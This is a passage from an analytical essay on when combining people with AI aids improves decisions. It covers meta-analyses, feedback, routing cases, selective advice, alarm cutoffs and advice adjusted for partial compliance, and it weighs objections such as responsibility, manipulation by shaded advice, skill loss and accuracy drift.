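*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

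The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. On this evidence, an organisation that cares only about measured performance should usually let a superior AI decide alone and use an inferior one as an adviser. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict what will happen in a particular workplace. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to pick one that was raised by chance.

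Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. A simpler possibility is that users give every aid about the same weight. Such users will gain from a weaker aid but do worse than a much stronger one would alone, as the row for cutoffs at ±0.54 shows.

Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the review, suggest that both explanations are partly right. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which either explanation would predict. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. For a yes-or-no judgment with independent errors, the best possible result at those accuracies would be about 84%. Participants probably recognised some of the images that the AI got wrong, and some participants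 had read descriptions of its accuracy on different types of image.

The overall result is similar for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers, hardly any of which were in that review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

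Before taking a decision away from people, a designer should check whether they had a fair chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

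None of those studies varied feedback within the experiment, so something else about them may explain the difference. Wiczorek and Meyer did vary it. Their students used the strong aid much better with feedback, but still did slightly worse than the aid alone. Feedback seems worth trying first wherever the right answer becomes known quickly, provided the designer then compares how well people perform using the aid with how well the aid performs alone.

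### Giving each party its own cases

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the person and AI together outperformed whichever of the two did better alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 run, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results than the others. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a lead for future experiments.

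Field data suggest one way to divide decisions between people and a tool. In an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of car parts, merchants overrode 71% of a forecasting tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were growing, where the tool had little history to learn from, and lowered it for products in decline. The retailer could have let the merchants decide about growing products and followed the tool's recommendations for declining ones.

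To see how much such a division can add, consider the earlier AI, which is right in 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. One case in five is unfamiliar. The user is right 60% of the time in both kinds of case and follows the AI in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. Suppose the software can tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
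| User alone | 60% |
| User sees advice in every case | 69% |
| User sees advice in familiar cases only | 72% |
| AI alone | 78% |
| AI decides familiar cases, user decides the rest | 84% |

Hiding the advice in unfamiliar cases helps, because the advice lowers the user's accuracy in those cases from 60% to 45%. Routing helps far more, because the user no longer rejects good advice in the familiar cases. Selective advice is mainly useful when the user has to make every decision or has information about the case that the software lacks.

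Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, worked out how software can learn when to show advice. They define the value of showing it in a particular case as

value of showing = expected error without the advice − expected error with it

The best policy is to show the advice only where this value is positive. If the organisation can show it in only some cases, the best ones to choose are those with the highest values. The value can be zero even where an AI is very accurate, because users would have got the case right anyway or would ignore the advice.

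Nobody can observe one person deciding the same case for the first time both with and without advice. The researchers therefore have different people decide each case under the two conditions and train a model to predict the error rate in each. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, so the policy may show advice where it does harm. If it shows advice whenever the predicted value is positive, the error rate can exceed that of users without any advice by at most

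√(share of cases with advice) × typical error of the predicted values

where the typical error is the root mean square. With advice in a quarter of cases and a typical error of ten percentage points, the possible harm is at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

On benchmark datasets, the learned policy did better than always or never showing advice. In two user studies, it did better than or about as well as letting people choose when to see the advice, depending on the task. Giacchetta and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the model's prediction had replaced the person's answer whenever the policy showed that prediction. The comparison suggests that people may follow unrequested advice less than advice they ask for.

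The method assumes that a person's response depends only on what they see in the current case. This assumption may stop holding in daily use, because users who notice that advice appears only in certain cases could start to treat its absence as information, much as they do when an alarm stays silent.

### Setting an alarm for the responses it will get

A designer who sets an alarm's cutoff by assuming that people act on every alarm may choose the wrong cutoff. In the airport screening experiment, screeners complied with 28% of alarms from the version that went off readily and 48% from the equally sensitive version that went off sparingly. The table applies those rates to 1,000 bags with explosives and 1,000 without, assuming screeners chose at random which alarms to follow.

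| | Alarms readily | Alarms sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with explosives: flagged | 860 | 600 |
| Bags with explosives: flagged and sent on | 241 | 288 |
| Harmless bags: flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless bags: flagged and sent on | 56 | 24 |

If screeners searched every flagged bag, the first version would find 260 more bombs and cause 150 more needless searches, which is surely worth it. At the observed compliance rates, the second version finds more bombs and causes fewer needless searches, so it is better however the two errors are weighed. The real screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they would have found more bombs with either version than these figures suggest, and the versions could rank differently. But the example shows why an airport should decide what happens after an alarm before it sets the cutoff, since the software should raise alarms readily if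 a search is compulsory.

For any alarm, the designer can use the earlier formulas to calculate the pair's hit rate and false alarm rate at each possible cutoff, weight misses and false alarms by their frequency and harm, and pick the cutoff with the least total harm. As Meyer and Kuchar point out, the user's best cutoff and the aid's depend on each other, so the designer has to calculate them together. For real users, the designer has to put measured responses into the formulas instead of optimal ones, and measure them again at the new setting, because people respond differently when alarms are right more or less often. Their response to silence matters too, because the sparing version misses 40% of explosives instead of 14%, which is dangerous if screeners relax when it stays silent.

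### When the best decision is not the best advice

Suppose a hospital knows its doctors will follow only some of a program's recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that the program should sometimes recommend something other than the best treatment.

Their smallest example has two decisions in a row. In a medical version, the doctor's usual treatment has a benefit of 0.50. A new treatment has a benefit of 0.55 if the doctor also takes the right next step. But doctors aren't used to it, and without advice they take a wrong next step, which lowers the benefit to −0.45. If doctors followed all of the program's advice, it should recommend the new treatment and then the right next step.

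Now let doctors follow each recommendation with a probability of one half, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway:

- They keep the usual treatment: 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25
- They switch and take the right next step: 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375
- They switch and take the wrong next step: 0.25 × (−0.45) = −0.1125

The total is 0.275, barely half of what the doctors achieved before they had the program. If they follow each recommendation with probability θ, the expected benefit is

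0.50 + θ × (θ − 0.95)

so recommending the new treatment pays only if doctors follow more than 95% of the advice. (The paper gives a breakpoint that works out at 90%, but its own formula for the benefit implies 95%.) Below that, the best advice is to keep the usual treatment, even though the new one, properly used, is better.

The problem arises because the first decision leads to a situation that the doctor handles badly. When decisions don't affect one another, as when a screener checks bags, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that partial compliance lowers the benefit of the advice but leaves the best recommendation unchanged. This result assumes that people would follow any recommendation equally often. If they accept some recommendations more readily than others, changing the advice can help even when decisions are separate. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended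 box size for orders on which workers were likely to overrule the software. Workers then deviated 19.3% less often, and packing took 4.5% less time.

The benefit of adjusting advice for partial compliance varies. In a simulated problem about when to repair a machine, with operators who would otherwise never repair it, the ordinary recommendations remained the best if operators followed at least 88% of them. With lower compliance, keeping those recommendations lost up to 13% of the achievable return. In this model, adjusted advice never does worse than existing practice, and its results never get worse as compliance rises, so adjusting the advice is no reason to stop trying to improve compliance.

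Users may also have a second adviser. An employee who gets a forecast from the company's system can also ask a chatbot, and the company may be able to predict the chatbot's answer. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, tested whether the first adviser can cancel out the second one's error. Their 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of grant applications. They made a first forecast, saw recommendations labelled as coming from a company AI and a personal AI, and then made a final forecast.

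In some rounds, the researchers set the company's recommendation as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the outcome was 500 and the personal AI gave 560, the company's system gave 440, so their average was exactly right. The final forecasts had a mean error of 24.9 with this shifted advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower with shifted advice to 4.5 higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that shifting helped.

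The errors didn't vanish because people also kept some of their own first forecast. In earlier rounds with both AIs, participants had given it a weight of 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the company's system and 0.28 for the personal AI. Someone with these weights who started at 600 would end up at

0.35 × 600 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560 ≈ 530

The experiment also favored the method because the researchers used the true outcome to compute the shift, which a company making a forecast wouldn't know. Shifted advice also misleads anyone who doesn't consult the second adviser. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's recommendation, they saw it in only about half of the rounds. Someone who didn't see it, and whose first forecast was exactly 500, would move to 461 if they gave the company's system a weight of 0.65, as participants did when it was the only adviser.

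### Objections to taking decisions away or shading advice

If a machine makes the decision, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Having a person sign off on the decision does not necessarily solve this. A user who is much less sensitive than the aid should almost never override it, so blaming that user for the aid's errors would punish them for following the best policy. An organisation can instead hold someone responsible for choosing the aid, setting its cutoff and deciding which cases it handles, since that person can change the results.

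The law may prevent a designer from fully automating a decision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to override them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation, and say the useful comparison is then between people with and without the AI. In both reviews, people with the AI did better on average than people without it. The designer's job is then to bring the user closer to the optimal policy, or to show advice only where it helps. Showing advice selectively carries its own legal risk, because a hospital might find it hard to defend withholding a correct warning from a doctor.

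Shaded advice can be criticized as manipulative. Liu and Sinchaisri did not tell participants that a recommendation might be deliberately off. Every calculation of the optimal policy treats the aid's output as evidence about the case, and users who discover that the output was deliberately altered can no longer tell how much weight to give it. They may then discount honest advice too. This seems a strong objection to offsetting a rival's error in secret, especially as the benefit is unproven. The company could instead tell employees that the chatbot's forecasts tend to be too high. The objection is weaker against the hospital program, which could recommend the usual treatment and state that the new one is better only with the right follow-up. It hardly applies to an alarm's cutoff, which the designer can explain to everyone.

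People who no longer make a decision may lose the skill to make it. The experiments in the two reviews can't show how serious this is, because they measured immediate performance. A partial remedy is to have users judge a random sample of cases before they see the aid's verdict. If the verdict is still used in those cases, the practice takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and it shows the organisation how well its staff currently decide without help.

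The strongest practical reason to keep a person involved is that an aid's accuracy can drift as the cases change. If the aid in the worked example falls from 93% to 80% accuracy and nobody notices, it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases on its own, but only 114 when paired with a user whose cutoffs stay at ±0.54. Before the drift, the same user added about 12 mistakes per 1,000 cases by overriding the aid too often. Keeping the user is therefore worthwhile if more than about one case in eight arises while the aid is at 80% accuracy, assuming that the user's own skill has not faded.

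Where the right answers are available, regular checks are an easier way to protect against a drop in the aid's accuracy. In 100 checked cases, the aid should make about 7 mistakes at its old accuracy and about 20 at its new one, a difference too large to put down to chance. An airport can easily run such checks by sending test bags through its scanners. Checking is much harder for a hospital that can compare its software only with the opinions of other radiologists, so an independent human reading is worth more there.
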